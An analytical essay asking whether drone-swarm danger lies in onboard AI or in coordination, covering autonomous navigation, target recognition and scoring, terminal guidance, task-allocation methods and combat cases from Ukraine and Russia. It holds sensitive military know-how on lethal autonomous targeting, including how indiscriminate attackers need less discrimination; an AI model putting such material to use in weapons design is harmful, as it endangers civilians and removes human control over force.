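# Drone swarms: does the catastrophic danger lie in each drone's AI or in their coordination?

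## What is a drone swarm, and what would make it a distinct threat?

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard. Most military drones fly, though armed forces also use them on land and at sea. Flying drones range from small quadcopters, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, to winged one-way drones that carry explosives for hundreds of kilometres and destroy themselves on the target. Small quadcopters now cause most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article carried by The Straits Times. Even the smallest drones can need up to six people each to control and maintain them, unless they follow a pre-programmed path. Armies would like one person to direct many drones, with the drones dividing the work among themselves.

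Public fear of drone swarms owes much to *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film released in 2017 by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the film, swarms of tiny drones recognise and kill people. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre. The film combined very large numbers of drones, drones that pick their own victims, and the image of a swarm acting together. Much of the later debate has also failed to separate these features, which makes it hard to tell which one is dangerous.

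### Number, autonomy and coordination

Number is how many drones take part. Autonomy is how much each drone does without a human. Much of this autonomy comes from onboard AI, software on the drone that navigates, recognises targets or steers the final approach without a radio link. An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and attacking targets without any more human action once someone has activated it. Coordination means the drones adjust to one another during the mission.

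A weapon can have a lot of one of these properties and none of the others. The US Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, is an autonomous weapon, but a single Phalanx has neither number nor coordination.

Drone light shows can use thousands of drones. On 3 February 2026, the Chinese company EHang Egret flew 22,580 over the city of Hefei from one computer, a world record according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). In an earlier show of 15,947 drones in Liuyang, each drone followed a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. If a drone fails in a purely scripted show, it leaves a hole in the picture because its neighbours aren't programmed to fill it.

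In a massed attack, many drones launch together but do not adjust to one another in flight. The simplest kind uses one-way drones with target coordinates loaded before take-off. Each drone needs enough autonomy to fly its route, but none to choose its target. Russia's largest massed attack came on 13–14 May 2026, when it launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). The attack killed 24 people in Kyiv. In November, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, a figure the newspaper could not verify. These counts show the scale of such raids but not how each drone navigated, and some drones may have been more capable than the simplest kind.

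A small group of drones that reassigns targets in flight is coordinated but not numerous. Auterion, an American company, makes software called Nemyx for this purpose. According to Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, in The Straits Times, an operator selects a target, the drones communicate to attack in order of priority, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. A US government video from January 2026 shows several drones with the software hitting targets in quick succession, but the video alone cannot prove that any drone changed its target because of another.

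Russia's V2U attack drone does something similar by sight. Each V2U in a group has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in a queue of targets. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. The method is fragile, since a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act out of turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

| | Number | Autonomy of each drone | Coordination in flight |
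|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted light show | 15,947 at Liuyang | Follows a stored path | None, except perhaps to avoid collisions |
| Massed attack, plainest version | 1,567 drones in Russia's largest raid | Flies to stored coordinates | None |
| Small group with Nemyx | Several | Attacks a target that an operator selected | One drone takes over another's target |

The largest groups of drones are the least coordinated. Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bomber drones under a single operator, and says it has since tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away.

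### Which of these is a swarm?

Experts disagree on what counts as a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) noted that some experts count two robots as a swarm, while others require at least 40.

Kallenborn's definition is the most useful starting point, partly because he also makes the best-known case that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction. He defines a drone swarm as several uncrewed platforms or weapons that share an objective and "autonomously alter their behavior based on communication with one another". The swarm can be any size and operate on land, at sea or in the air, with its members side by side or miles apart. They can be identical, or some can carry sensors while others carry weapons. The definition excludes what he calls drones en masse, where humans coordinate all the actions, either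 live or through a program written in advance.

He gives three reasons for drawing the line there. First, when people must manage the whole group, their attention limits how large and complex it can become. Second, a defender can attack a swarm by disrupting communication between its drones, a weakness that drones en masse lack. Third, anyone can buy drones and launch them together, but getting them to communicate and change their behaviour is a serious technical problem, especially for non-state groups.

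Kallenborn does not always apply his own definition consistently. He gives the 2018 Winter Olympics light show as an example of swarm behaviour, but Intel, which ran the show, describes a pre-recorded and choreographed event with 1,218 drones. By his definition, those were drones en masse. This matters for the argument about danger because, in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, he cites Intel's progress from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018 as a sign of how easily swarms grow. That progress is good evidence that scripted flight scales up, but only weak evidence that larger numbers of drones can coordinate with each other.

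*Defining the Swarm* (Haider and Schmidt, 2022), by two German officers at a NATO-accredited centre for air power, defines a swarm more loosely, as "a formation of multiple entities, which display coordinated behaviour towards an objective". The definition deliberately leaves out how the coordination comes about, so it covers remotely piloted drones that appear to act together, a well-timed massed attack and arguably a light show. Haider and Schmidt reason that a defender watching drones approach cannot see the software inside them, and should treat a group that seems to operate together as a swarm until shown otherwise. This is sensible advice for an air-defence crew, but the definition is much less useful for finding out whether coordination causes the danger, because it groups coordinated drones with drones that merely look coordinated.

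Verbruggen's *Drone swarms* (2021) defines a true swarm more strictly, as a group whose units interact, share goals and respond to their surroundings as a collective. She excludes the Olympic show, a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy with several remotely controlled drones, and groups whose drones take commands from a single application and do not communicate with each other. By this standard, she concluded in February 2021 that no swarm had yet reached the battlefield. In May of that year, Israel used what Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, calls the first combat swarm, but how those drones communicated remains unclear, so it is hard to say whether they met her standard.

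Some of this disagreement is about whether "swarm" describes a result or the process that produces it. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare a light show with a flock of starlings and a Chicago charity race in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks drift down a river. The ducks appear to flock, but hardly anyone calls them a swarm. Engineers tend to call the light show a swarm because they judge by the result, while biologists do not because they judge by the process behind it. The process is what matters here because the question is what causes the danger.

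A swarm is several drones that adjust their behaviour to one another during the mission to pursue a shared goal. This definition is close to Kallenborn's, but it clearly includes drones that coordinate by watching each other, as the V2Us do, as well as those that exchange messages. A central controller (one person, computer or AI model) may assign tasks to all the drones over communication links, or coordination may be decentralised, with each drone deciding what to do based on its own sensors and its neighbours' signals or movements.

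### Two kinds of catastrophe

Writers on drone swarms use "catastrophic" for two outcomes that need different evidence.

One kind of catastrophe is mass killing in an attack, though there is no agreed threshold for it. Kallenborn mentions one or two thousand casualties as possible cut-offs and argues that armed swarms could exceed any chosen cut-off. *Swarms* (Moyes, 2019), a summary for the British campaign group Article 36, records the related fear of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". The relevant evidence is how many drones reach people and how many people each one kills.

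The other is the seizure or loss of control over armed force. Seizure means that a person or faction gains command of the drones and uses them to take power or keep it unlawfully. Loss of control means that the rightful commanders can no longer direct or stop the drones, because an intruder has taken over the system or the software does things that nobody ordered. Either could happen with few deaths. For example, a force that surrounds a parliament may not need to fire. Swarms raise this worry because one order can move many weapons, whoever gives it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that humans cannot direct every unit in a large swarm, so they have to control the swarm as a whole.

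### How to tell whether the swarm matters

A swarm that could cause a catastrophe in either sense is a distinct threat if the same drones, in the same number and with the same onboard AI, could not do that harm without coordination. If they still could, the danger comes from the drones themselves or from how many there are.

A swarm has to be compared with a competent uncoordinated attack. Suppose ten drones attack ten parked trucks, and each drone destroys the truck it reaches. If every drone picks a truck at random, some will pick the same one. Each truck escapes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the attack destroys about 6.5 trucks on average. A swarm that divides up the trucks destroys all ten, but so does a massed attack whose planners assigned each drone its own truck before launch. If the defence shoots down three drones on the way, the planned attack and the swarm each destroy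 seven trucks, though the swarm's survivors can switch to the seven most valuable. Coordination has made the attack better, but not different in kind. To pass the test, it must make an attack catastrophic that otherwise would not be, rather than just reduce the number of drones the attacker needs.

Comparing a drone swarm with a simple massed attack may not isolate the effect of coordination, because coordination and autonomy tend to occur together. Kallenborn argues that a massive swarm would probably need autonomous targeting as well as autonomous movement, since people could not manage so many drones. Even if removing coordination alone prevented the harm, we still wouldn't know whether coordination was enough to cause it or whether the drones also had to choose their own targets.

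So a further comparison is needed, between coordinated drones that select targets onboard and coordinated drones that do not. In the second group, a person or a central computer picks the targets and needs a way to send them to the drones, which only divide them up and strike. The Nemyx system, where the operator selects the target, is already close to this. If the second group could do as much harm as the first, banning weapons that choose their own targets would not remove the danger. Otherwise, the danger requires both coordination and onboard target selection, and removing either would help.

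We can use these comparisons to test four views of where the danger lies. Russell thinks it lies in the onboard AI, because weapons that find their own targets let an attacker launch as many as it likes, which makes them weapons of mass destruction. Verbruggen thinks it lies in the coordination, because the harm of swarms comes from their collective nature and not from the individual units. A third view is that the danger comes from whoever or whatever commands the whole force, however simple the drones are. Or the danger may be mainly a matter of numbers, as it seems to Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He estimates in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that about 10 per cent of drones get through, so launching more means more hits.

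## What can a drone's onboard AI do with no link to anyone?

Russell's view that the danger lies in the onboard AI depends on how much one drone can do by itself. Armies want self-reliant drones mainly because jamming (transmitting radio noise to keep a receiver from picking out the signal it needs) can cut a drone off from both its pilot and satellite positioning. The drone then has to work out where it is, recognise what its camera sees, choose a target and steer into it. Each task needs its own software, and many drones carry only some of it.

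The computers that run a drone's onboard AI can be small and cheap. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes Ukrainian modules smaller than a bar of soap that contain a chip, software and sometimes a camera. One module, from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. The software is largely made up of small neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), each trained for a narrow job such as spotting vehicles.

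### Finding the way without satellites

A drone can estimate its position from its own movements. Accelerometers and gyroscopes sense changes in speed and direction. Visual odometry calculates how far the drone has moved by measuring how far the ground shifts in the image between one camera frame and the next. Both methods add each new movement to the last estimated position, so small errors build up over a long flight. Terrain matching corrects these errors by comparing the view below with satellite images loaded before take-off.

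Ukraine's long-range strike drones must be able to fly without a link because they have to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide. People plan their routes in advance, and a route can have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute. At the time of the CSIS study, the Lyutyi could cross much of western Russia by itself, but a human still steered most of its final approach.

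Camera-based navigation only works if the ground has enough visible detail. The American company Skydio could at first use it only below 30 metres because too few distinct features were visible from higher up. Better software later raised the limit to 300 metres. The Ukrainian VGI-9 targeting system has a much simpler fallback. When jamming disrupts the link, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

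Some combat evidence supports the more advanced methods. In 2024, the American firm Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then launched a V-BAT from 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. This account comes from CSIS, which drew on conversations with the company. The mission shows that the drone could navigate without satellites, but it still needed a working radio to report what it found.

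### Recognising objects

The drone recognises objects by passing each camera image through a neural network. The network draws a box around anything it detects and gives it a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score. It learns to do this from large numbers of images that people have labelled. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of test images, including tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. According to CSIS, the range at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions.

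A box in an image is not yet a place on the ground. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering account by a Swedish company that makes onboard AI, explains how its drone gets from one to the other. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, so the software works it out from how large the object appears:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle 3 metres tall takes up 10 pixels, the vehicle is 300 metres away. If the box is one pixel too short, the estimate rises to 333 metres. The software also infers the object's real size from its class, so mistaking one kind of vehicle for another can make the estimated position wrong.

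Scaleout reduces these errors by averaging repeated sightings and giving more weight to the more certain ones. It reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent for single frames, and a combined estimate within one or two metres of the target. These are the maker's own figures, from a test in Sweden with three types of military vehicle. The computer took about 30 milliseconds to process an image, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres.

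People decide which classes the network learns and label the examples. They may also check what the network finds during the mission, but only if they have a link to the drone.

### Following a marked target or choosing one

News reports often call a drone autonomous without making clear who chose the target. With The Fourth Law's module, a pilot sees a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard AI takes over the flying. The drone can then finish the attack without a link, but the pilot chose the target. With an autonomous weapon, people supply only a place to search and a description of what to attack.

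Scaleout's software scores every detected object and selects the highest-scoring one to attack. The company does not publish its formula, but a made-up one shows how such a ranking works. In this example, the score is 0.7 times the target's military value plus 0.3 times the network's confidence in its identification. A radar vehicle with a value of 1 and a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.88, while a truck with a value of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.95 scores about 0.57, so the drone attacks the radar vehicle. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the truck scores 0.84 and the radar vehicle 0.68, so the drone attacks the truck. Whoever sets the weights before launch decides how readily the drone will attack something valuable that it may have misidentified.

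In January 2026, a drone with Scaleout's software carried out a whole attack of this kind at a demonstration in Sweden. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone was a low-cost model from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. It searched for about 200 seconds, located several targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. People had set the mission's parameters, and someone had to press a button to start the system. The drone also relied on a human-drawn map, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

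The drone chose its target by applying priorities that people had given it. One staged mission shows that the functions can work together, but not how often they fail. A pilot was also standing by to take over, which would be impossible if the drone had lost its link.

Auterion's combat figures are much larger but harder to interpret. Its head, Lorenz Meier, claims that drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds with automatic target recognition, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of the news agency's August article. Meier also says that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing the strike, so even those hundreds don't show a drone choosing and attacking a target on its own. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on the numbers, and the hit rate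 can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The drones operated singly, so none of these strikes depended on a swarm.

A Russian strike on 6 July 2026 is closer to a drone acting alone. A winged Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the station and left it to pick out an object there, probably a propane tank.

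Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think so. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they flew in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. The drones contained Jetson Orin computers, which the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computers weren't encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

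This is good evidence that Russia has put target selection on board its drones, though most of it comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two drones other than the one that killed the civilians, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The evidence that onboard target selection caused the deaths is weaker. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone flying to stored coordinates could have hit the same wall.

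| | What people decided | What the drone decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's module | The exact target | How to steer into it | Company interviews and a demonstration to CSIS |
| Auterion's automatic recognition | Whether to attack the target it found | Which target to propose | Meier's claim of hundreds of strikes |
| Swedish test | The mission's parameters and when to start | Which vehicle to attack | One staged mission |
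| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Which petrol station to attack | Which object to hit there | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian investigators examined |

Until recently, only the first kind of system was in wide use. Both armies have worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. But Meduza reports that at scale they have used it only to lock on to targets an operator has already chosen. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding in March 2025 that fully autonomous systems had not reached the battlefield, unless he meant drones that had locked on to targets a pilot had marked.

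### Steering onto the target

Terminal guidance takes over once someone or something has chosen a target. The software finds the target in each new camera frame and measures how far it is from where it should appear if the drone were on course. Call this error *e*. Scaleout's drone corrects it with a standard method called PID control:

correction = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of past errors) + K₃ × (how fast e is changing)

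The first term turns the drone towards the target. The second corrects persistent errors, such as those caused by a steady crosswind, and the third keeps the drone from turning too far. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set the weight of each term. The drone repeats the calculation 30 to 50 times a second.

A human pilot has to work with much older information than an onboard system does. CSIS reports that the signal between pilot and drone is delayed by two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres. Onboard steering avoids this delay and lets the drone carry on if the signal disappears. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on to the target from further away and let the drone cross the jammed area by itself. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds.

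If Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it flies to where it last saw the target and looks again. With the VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. Once the link is lost, nobody can correct the aim or call off the attack.

### How much does terminal guidance raise the hit rate?

CSIS gives the best-known estimates: drones with autonomous navigation (which in the study includes terminal guidance) succeed in about 70 to 80 per cent of attacks, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers in interviews. The figures do not come from a trial that sent both kinds of drone against the same targets in the same conditions, and companies that sell the technology have a reason to overstate its success.

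How much terminal guidance helps depends on who would otherwise be flying. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Compared with those pilots, terminal guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7, less than CSIS's headline figure of three to four. Much of the benefit is that a soldier with half an hour to a day of training can outperform an expert, which makes it easier to use more drones because good pilots are scarce.

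Onboard AI also makes each drone more likely to hit its target. If every drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, an attacker needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. These figures roughly match CSIS's report that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. With the higher hit rate, a hundred drones would score 75 hits instead of 15 without coordinating, the same gain as using five times as many drones.

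There are two reasons not to rely on that fivefold gain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all, and units may have saved the few they had for easier or more suitable attacks. A strike also counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the part that would destroy it.

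### Where recognition fails

A neural network can mistake a feature common in its training images for the thing it is supposed to find. In June 2026, the Pentagon tested drones from several companies in Swarm Forge, a competition to develop autonomous swarms. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official told Bloomberg he thought the mistake came from the drones' earlier training to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

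This example is more informative than a manufacturer's demonstration because the customer reported the failure. The drones apparently made two mistakes, as the pickups were the wrong kind of vehicle and in the wrong place. A human caught the mistakes, but only because the drones could send a request for approval.

Makers acknowledge the same weakness. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, said that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. Heavy fog also hampered the company's detection models in its Swedish winter test. To fix this, Scaleout retrains the models on new images and sends them to the drones, but a drone that has lost its link has to finish the mission with the model it took off with.

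Enemies can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. CSIS says that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also that decoys and camouflage confuse the AI. Both can be true if the AI has learned to spot the enemy's tricks from last month but not the new ones. Ukrainian developers keep retraining their models for this reason. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for drones to recognise.

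Telling friend from enemy is harder still because the difference may not be visible. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed vehicles. Telling soldiers from civilians has the same problem. The Ukrainian company ZIR says its software can recognise targets such as infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, but recognising a civilian car doesn't reveal whether soldiers are using it or a family is fleeing in it. A wounded soldier who can no longer fight is protected by the laws of war, yet may look much like one who is taking cover. A commander may know the difference from other sources, but an isolated drone has only its sensors and whatever information people loaded before launch.

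### Why a careless attacker has an easier job

These errors matter most when military targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10 military trucks and 200 civilian ones. A drone's software recognises 90 per cent of the military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian trucks for military ones. It will flag 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its proposed targets will be civilian.

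A force that wants to avoid killing civilians can require the drone to be more confident before it attacks. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, but the drone now recognises only half of the military trucks. It flags five of the ten military trucks and one of the 200 civilian trucks, so one target in six is still civilian. A force that doesn't care whom it hits can treat all 210 trucks as targets, and needs only software that recognises trucks of any kind.

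Caution also makes a force easier to stop. Having a person approve each target is the surest way to catch a mistake like the one with the pickups, but it requires a link, which an enemy can jam. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so the enemy had nothing to jam, but nobody could stop them from hitting the wrong thing.

Any attacker's drones can hit walls, get lost in fog or strike decoys. If the attacker wants to kill only certain people, as in *Slaughterbots*, the drones must also tell one person from another. But an attacker who wants to hit anyone in a crowded place may not need onboard target selection, because a person can load the coordinates before launch. The drones then only need to find the place, which long-range strike drones can already do.

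## How do drones coordinate, and do they need a central controller?

Drones that can each find and hit a target may still all attack the same one. To divide targets among themselves, they need some information about what the others are doing. Each drone can get this from a controller, by radio from the other drones, or by watching them.

The usual way of sorting these methods comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (2014), he argued that cooperating robots would bring greater mass, coordination and speed to war. His follow-up article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), describes four ways to coordinate them.

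### From a central controller to simple rules

Under central control, each drone sends its position and what its sensors have found to one controller, which sends back a task. Because the controller has information from the whole group, it can work out a good plan quickly. But the links need high bandwidth to carry all of that information. The controller can give a lost drone's task to another drone, but if the controller itself is lost, the drones have only their last orders.

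In a hierarchy, squad leaders sit between the controller and the other drones. Each drone reports to its squad leader, which sends a summary to the controller and divides the squad's orders among its members. If an ordinary drone crashes, its squad leader can reassign its task, but losing the leader cuts off the whole squad unless another member can take over. Scharre gives an example from computer strategy games, where researchers used one layer of software to decide when to attack, another to move whole squads and a third to handle tactics within each squad.

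In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange votes or bids with one another until they agree who does what. The messages can be short, so a low-bandwidth link is enough. The group can survive the loss of any one drone, but the others have to notice the loss and agree on who takes over its task.

Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each drone follows simple rules for reacting to what it observes nearby, such as how far to stay from its closest neighbours, and these reactions together produce the group's behaviour, as in a flock of birds. If one drone drops out, its neighbours react to the gap. Animals can also coordinate by changing their surroundings, which is how termites build complex structures. However, a drone group coordinating this way may need many rounds of adjustment to reach a good solution, and a commander may not be able to predict what it will do.

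Consensus and emergent coordination are both decentralised, so an enemy has no central controller to destroy or hijack, though it could still capture some of the drones. Scharre compares such a swarm to the Allied paratroopers accidentally scattered across Normandy on D-Day. This wrecked the Allies' plans, but the Germans found the many small groups nearly impossible to counter. Scharre says such troops can work from guidance as simple as running towards gunfire and shooting anyone not dressed like them. Drones would struggle with the second instruction because their software can't reliably tell friend from enemy.

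A swarm can use more than one method. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use bandwidth when it has it and fall back on decentralised decisions when it doesn't. A swarm can also use different methods at different levels, with humans setting the strategy, a central computer assigning areas and the drones in each area reacting to one another.

### Three drones and three tasks

An example shows what a central controller adds. Drones A, B and C have to divide three tasks, one each. The table gives each drone's flight time to each task in minutes.

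| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Drone C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

With central control, each drone sends its three flight times to the controller. The controller compares the six possible plans and picks the one with the lowest total, which sends A to task 2, B to task 1 and C to task 3, for 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 minutes. Drone A gives up its nearest task because B would otherwise have much further to fly. The drones send three reports and the controller sends three orders, so the plan takes six messages.

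If the enemy destroys the controller after the reports arrive but before the orders go out, no drone has a task. If only B's order gets lost, A and C carry on as planned and no drone does task 1. The controller won't detect this unless the drones confirm their orders, which raises the message count to nine.

In a simple auction, each drone that still needs a task broadcasts a bid for the nearest one available, and the lowest bid for each task wins. In the first round, A bids 4 for task 1, B bids 5 for task 1 and C bids 6 for task 3. A and C win, and B then broadcasts that it will take task 2, the only one left. This takes four broadcasts, or eight messages if each drone has to contact the others separately.

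The total flight time is now 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 minutes, three more than under the central plan, and the last drone arrives after nine minutes instead of six. This happened because A took its nearest task without allowing for the effect on B, not because any drone made a mistake. More elaborate auctions can find the 16-minute plan by letting drones outbid one another for tasks that already have a winner, but they need more rounds.

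The auction doesn't depend on a central controller, but it fails if the drones receive different information. Suppose A's bid doesn't reach B. B's own bid is then the lowest it has on record for task 1, so both A and B fly there and no drone does task 2. If the enemy shoots A down after it wins task 1, the other drones leave that task alone because their records still assign it to A. Regular signals from each drone would reveal both problems but would add radio traffic.

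With three drones, neither method needs many messages, but in larger groups an auction can need far more than a central controller. A controller needs 200 messages to collect reports from 100 drones and send them orders. In an auction, drones that start from the same place will often prefer the same tasks, and at worst each round assigns only one task. For 100 drones, that takes 100 + 99 + 98 + ... + 1 = 5,050 broadcasts, each of which has to reach all the drones still bidding. Drones can reduce this traffic by bidding only against their neighbours, but then two groups may claim the same task.

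### Coordination by sight

Drone B could also coordinate with A without messages. It could head for task 1, see A ahead of it and turn towards task 2. Russia's V2U attack drones use a similar method, with coloured wings that mark each drone's place in the queue.

Queues of this kind are older than drone swarms. The Straits Times gives the example of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. When a crew fires several together, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The V2U adds a check on the drone in front. Suppose a red drone leads, followed by an orange one and a yellow one. The orange drone has to recognise the red one, watch its dive and judge whether it hit. If the red drone missed, the orange one attacks the same target. The yellow drone then has to notice the change, or no drone attacks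 the orange drone's original target.

Russia first used the V2U in combat in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimates that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day by mid-May. They usually flew in groups of two to about six. He says that on 24 May seven of them formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving towards cars and people at the marketplace. He also says the drones used the colours on their wings to recognise one another and stay in formation, although Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions markings on only one of the seven.

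V2Us may not coordinate by sight alone. Ukrainian military intelligence found a router and a Ukrainian SIM card inside one, and Long War Journal presumes that the drones could communicate over mobile-phone or Wi-Fi links. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and that they coordinated through visual markings. Russia has changed the design over time, so both findings may be right about different drones. There is fairly good evidence that V2Us attack in groups, but accounts of how they coordinate are mostly inferred from their paint and the way they fly.

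A laboratory experiment shows much more clearly how drones can coordinate without radio. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) used three small quadcopters to protect a ground robot from a fourth. The defenders had no satellite positioning and exchanged no messages. Each one used the positions of the robot and of the defenders ahead of and behind it in their circle.

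To surround the robot evenly, the three defenders had to stay 120 degrees apart. Each followed this rule, with the gaps measured as angles around the circle:

circling speed = standard speed + K × (1 ÷ gap behind − 1 ÷ gap ahead)

If the two gaps are equal, the terms in brackets cancel and the drone keeps its standard speed. If the drone ahead is too close, the last term grows and the drone slows down. In the experiment, K was 2.1. A drone with a gap of 90 degrees (1.57 radians) ahead and 150 degrees (2.62 radians) behind would slow by about 0.53 radians, or 31 degrees, per second.

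Each drone's calculation involves only its two neighbours, so it doesn't get harder as the group grows. If one drone fails, its neighbours spread out to fill the gap. The team had proved in earlier work that the rule still holds when drones join or leave.

In the test, a person drove the ground robot at up to 0.36 metres per second. When the attacker came within 3.5 metres, the defenders flew to the robot and circled it. When the attacker came within 1 metre of the robot, they moved in to ram the attacker, though the researchers made them stop 2 centimetres short and land to protect the hardware. The defenders kept at least half a metre apart while circling, but the angles between them varied from 60 to 180 degrees, mainly because the robot kept changing speed and each drone made its own estimate of that speed.

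Silveria and colleagues showed that three drones can coordinate without radio if they know where their neighbours are. The quadcopters were too small to carry the sensors this requires, so a motion-capture system in the room measured their positions, and the researchers added random errors to imitate an onboard sensor. They also assumed that each drone could see in every direction with nothing blocking its view. They did not test whether drones could locate their neighbours with their own sensors in smoke, in darkness or among trees.

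### What armies have used in combat

The swarm that Israel used in Gaza in 2021 tracked down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to The Straits Times. Without knowing how its drones communicated, we can't tell whether they needed a central controller.

The Ukrainian army's use of Swarmer's software is better documented. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report from September of that year. Units had been using the software for most of a year before its use became widely known that month. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, another summary of the Journal's reporting.

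A typical Swarmer group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets an area to search, watches the reconnaissance drone's video and orders a strike on a target. The drones then decide which bomber attacks and when, based on each bomber's distance, battery and remaining bombs. They continue until they detect that they have destroyed the target. The operator can call off the mission but can transmit to the group only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder.

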